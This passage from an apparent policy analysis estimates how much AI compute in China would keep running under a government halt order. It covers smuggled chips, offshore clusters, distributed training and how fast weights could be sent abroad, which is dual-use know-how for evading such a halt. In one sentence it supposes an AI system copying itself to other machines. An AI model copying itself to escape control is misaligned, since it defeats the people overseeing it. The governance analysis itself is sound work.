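With the end-2025 inputs, the assumption about smuggled chips affects the estimate most. Going from strong to weak control increases the compute that keeps running after a halt order by 297,000 H100e of smuggled chips, 265,000 H100e of offshore compute and 108,000 H100e of legal compute. Smuggled chips make up about a quarter of total compute, but more than half of the compute that keeps running in the middle case. With the newer inputs, the assumption about offshore compute matters slightly more than the one about smuggled chips.

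The size of the smuggled pool is also very uncertain. Epoch AI's range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e, which would put the middle-case residual between about 265,000 and 658,000 H100e. Both calculations assume the same level of control by Beijing, so the difference comes entirely from the estimate of smuggled chips.

The middle case also assumes that smuggled chips are much harder for Beijing to find than legal ones, which may be wrong. Selling them is not illegal inside China, and some owners have described them in loan filings. If Beijing could stop 95% of them, as it does with legal chips in the middle case, the computing that could continue would fall from 376,000 H100e to 211,000, or just under 9%. Much of the apparent weakness in Beijing's control therefore depends on whether Beijing can find the chips that were hidden from Washington.

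Each additional percent of chips left running matters most in the legal pool, the largest, where it adds 12,000 H100e, compared with 6,600 in the smuggled pool. A single exemption could add more. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre near Hohhot, in Inner Mongolia, had 81,000 H100e in August 2026. If officials let that site continue, perhaps for defence work, it alone would exceed the entire residual under strong control.

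The offshore pool may already be shrinking because of the American rule on remote access. Asian data centres that had counted on Chinese tenants are offering spare capacity to American buyers, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. The hourly price of renting Nvidia's B300 chip fell 7% in a few weeks. But The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* reports that traders in China have begun stockpiling restricted chips because they expect tighter enforcement. In the middle case, every 100,000 H100e that moved from rented sites abroad to China's grey market would add 10,000 H100e to the residual.

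### From chips to models

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, so 40% of peak is a reasonable assumption for a well-run cluster. In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, 100,000 H100s would perform:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ operations

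The next table compares this with some known models. Meta published the figure for Llama, and the others are Epoch AI estimates that could be wrong by a factor of two or more. The last column assumes 1,200 H100s, a plausible size for a hidden cluster.

| Model | Released | Training operations | On 100,000 H100s | On 1,200 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 6 days | 17 months |
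| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 4 × 10²⁵ | 11 days | 2.5 years |
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 1 day | About 3 months |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 5 months | 33 years |

A training run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations would have been among the largest in the world in early 2025 but would probably be well behind the leaders now. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the compute used to train the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. If that rate has continued since Grok 4, the largest runs of late 2026 use about 3 × 10²⁷ operations, ten times as many.

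In the middle case, 376,000 H100e could in theory perform about 1.2 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days. Colossus 2, the largest American AI data centre, has about three times as much compute, judging by Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei's Hohhot site has 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. Even if every chip still running were in one building, China probably could not match the largest American training runs, though it could still train a very capable model.

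A developer with less compute can also make up some of the difference by distilling from other models. According to ServerNews, IFP estimated that the United States had roughly 16 times as much compute for AI training as China, but that leading Chinese models were only about 6.5 months behind. It gave distillation as one important reason. During a halt, a developer could distil from a foreign model that was still improving, so counting operations probably understates what small clusters could produce.

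### Why scattered chips do not add up

Chips in 300 different places cannot do the work of a single cluster with the same number of chips, because the chips in a training run have to exchange results constantly. Each group of chips uses its own part of the data to calculate changes to the model's parameters, and the groups combine their results before the next step. For a model with 100 billion parameters, each group's results come to about 200 gigabytes per step at two bytes per parameter.

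Inside a cluster, a 400-gigabit link can carry 200 gigabytes in four seconds, and engineers divide the work among many such links. Sending the same data over an ordinary 100-megabit internet connection takes about 4.4 hours. If each step required one such transfer, a run of 100,000 steps would spend about 50 years sending data.

Researchers have found ways for groups to exchange results much less often. In 2023 a Google DeepMind team published DiLoCo, a method that has each group train by itself for about 500 steps before sharing its changes. In small models this caused little loss of quality. In the example above, it would cut the number of exchanges from 100,000 to 200, and the time spent sending data to about 37 days.

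The company Prime Intellect used a version of this method to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on up to 112 H100s across three continents in late 2024. The run needed about 6 × 10²² operations, roughly a fiftieth of DeepSeek V3's. In May 2025 the company released INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters that it made by further training an existing Alibaba model. Scattered machines generated answers to maths and programming problems, and a central group of chips used the graded answers to improve the model. Other groups have since attempted larger models on scattered machines.

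These results show that training across distant sites is possible, but the owners of hidden chips would face further problems:

- With methods like DiLoCo, each site normally has to hold a full working copy of the model. Training typically needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a model with a trillion parameters would need at least 200 H100s at every site.
- Slow sites hold up the fast ones, and a mixture of Nvidia and Huawei chips makes this worse.
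- Every owner has to trust the others during a crackdown, when one informant could expose the whole group.

Introl, a data-centre contractor, says in *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* that a Chinese research network opened in December 2025 links 40 cities by fibre-optic cable and achieves 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre. The article does not establish that anyone has trained a leading model at that efficiency. Even if the claim is true, the network would be of little help to someone evading a halt order, because Beijing could shut it down. It would be more useful to a powerful developer that had permission to keep working and wanted to combine several legal sites.

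How far each pool is split up therefore matters as much as its size. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged about 1,200 GPUs for listings of whole servers and 400 for individual cards. CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers may also divide their stock among many buyers, so one listing may not become one cluster. If the middle case's 198,000 H100e of smuggled compute were split into clusters of 1,200 chips, there would be 165 clusters. Each could train a model like DeepSeek V3 in about three months, but none could train a leading model of 2026 in a useful time.

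Some smuggled compute is more concentrated than this. The Information reported in late 2025 that DeepSeek was training with thousands of smuggled Blackwell chips, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*. But Beijing would have little trouble finding DeepSeek.

Offshore compute is concentrated in much larger clusters. If ByteDance's planned Aolani cluster in Malaysia, at about 90,000 H100e, were finished and kept running for 90 days, it could perform nearly 3 × 10²⁶ operations. It would account for three-quarters of the middle case's offshore residual and would be far more useful for training than the larger number of smuggled chips.

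If a halt order failed to stop 5% of the legal chips, those still running might be spread across 600 rooms with 100 chips each, or they might all be in one protected cluster of 60,000. The number of chips is the same in both cases, but only the single cluster could train a model near the frontier.

### Three kinds of halt

#### Large training runs

Beijing could enforce a halt order most effectively against large training runs. ChinaTalk counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips when it estimates how much compute China can use for frontier training, and a halt order could use a similar threshold. China has 52 AI computing centres with more than 10,000 chips each, according to 24 часа, few enough for Beijing to keep inspectors at every one. There are more sites with 2,000 to 10,000 chips, but most would still need a lot of electricity and specialised staff.

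If the main aim is to stop China from producing a new leading model, Beijing should worry most about the largest cluster still running. The total amount of computing that continues is a misleading measure of that risk. Most smuggled chips matter little because they are probably too scattered to train such a model. An offshore lease that the parent firm does not end and an official exemption at home are greater risks. Local governments would matter mainly at the larger centres they own.

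#### All training

A ban on all training would also cover small experiments and fine-tuning, which is further training to adapt an existing model to a particular task. One eight-GPU server can fine-tune a small model in hours. Smuggled chips, idle city-owned centres and private server rooms would be useful for this work, so unregistered GPUs and local officials' failure to enforce the ban would matter much more than they do for large runs.

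Such a ban would also be hard to check while companies could still run finished models. In reinforcement learning, the kind of training used for INTELLECT-2, most of the chips may spend their time generating answers, which from outside looks much like answering customers. An inspector would have to find out whether anyone was using the answers to change the model's parameters. This problem will grow if running finished models, known as inference, takes up most of China's AI compute. Liu Wenqiang, a senior official at a Chinese industry research centre, expects inference's share to reach 85% by 2030, according to 24 часа.

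#### Running existing models

A ban on running models would quickly close the big public chatbots, because regulators know who runs them and can cut them off from their users. Stopping other uses of models would be much harder. ChinaTalk's demand-side study of April 2026 estimated that about 237,000 H100e working continuously could meet all of China's demand for inference. In the middle case, more than that would remain available after a halt order. Even the 75,000 H100e left under strong control could have met nearly a third of the demand estimated in April, although demand has probably grown since.

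Beijing might not want to halt all AI computing. The same study estimated that systems recommending videos and products use 30,000 H100e, and that government surveillance, military-adjacent and industrial systems use another 45,000. These were the study's least certain estimates, and some of this work runs on other kinds of chips. If Beijing exempted all these uses, it would deliberately leave about as much compute running as it would fail to stop under strong control.

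An order to a model's developer would not stop others from running copies that have been openly released. The Wire China's *Surrounding American AI from the South* (2026) reports that developers in Indonesia and elsewhere can use and modify Chinese models for free. One of these models, DeepSeek V4, has 1.6 trillion parameters. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, it takes up about 800 gigabytes and fits on one eight-chip H200 server, which has about 1,130 gigabytes of fast memory. A 31-billion-parameter model such as Google's Gemma 4 would take up about 16 gigabytes at the same compression and could run on a good gaming computer.

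Beijing could ask websites to remove the files and punish people in China who used them. It could not find every copy, and people abroad would have no reason to delete theirs. The number of large clusters Beijing controls would therefore matter little for this kind of halt.

### Hours, weeks and months

If officials stop a large training run several hours late, the extra computing rarely affects whether the run produces a usable model. But engineers could use those hours to send the model abroad. At one byte per parameter, a model the size of DeepSeek V4 takes up 1.6 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second line can transfer in about 21 minutes. A delay of hours would also matter if Beijing issued the order because an AI system was already causing harm or copying itself to other machines.

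If training runs last 90 days and start at evenly spaced times, a one-day delay in carrying out a halt order would let about 1% of the runs in progress finish. A one-week delay would let about 8% finish, and a three-week delay about 23%. Officials could reduce these shares by stopping the runs closest to completion first, but they would have to know each developer's schedule.

In the middle case, Beijing eventually stops about 2.07 million H100e and leaves 376,000 running. If it takes a week to stop anything, the 2.07 million do as much work in that week as the 376,000 do in about five and a half weeks. For a one-month halt, Beijing would gain more from acting a few days sooner than from finding the last hidden chips.

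A halt of several months reverses that priority, because the residual computing adds up over time. A hidden cluster of 1,200 H100s would have time to train a model like DeepSeek V3, and a developer could move its staff abroad and rent machines there. The residual could shrink as inspectors found more sites, or grow as their attention faded and owners restarted their machines, as happened with cryptocurrency mining.

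New chips could also increase the amount of computing that continues during a long halt. China's official AI compute grew by 146% in the year to September 2026, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If Beijing banned the use of chips but let companies keep making and importing them, and China's compute grew by another 146% in a year, a 15% leak at the end of that year would equal 37% of the compute China had when the halt began. Companies would probably buy fewer chips if they could not legally use them, but those willing to break the ban would have plenty of cheap, idle hardware to choose from.
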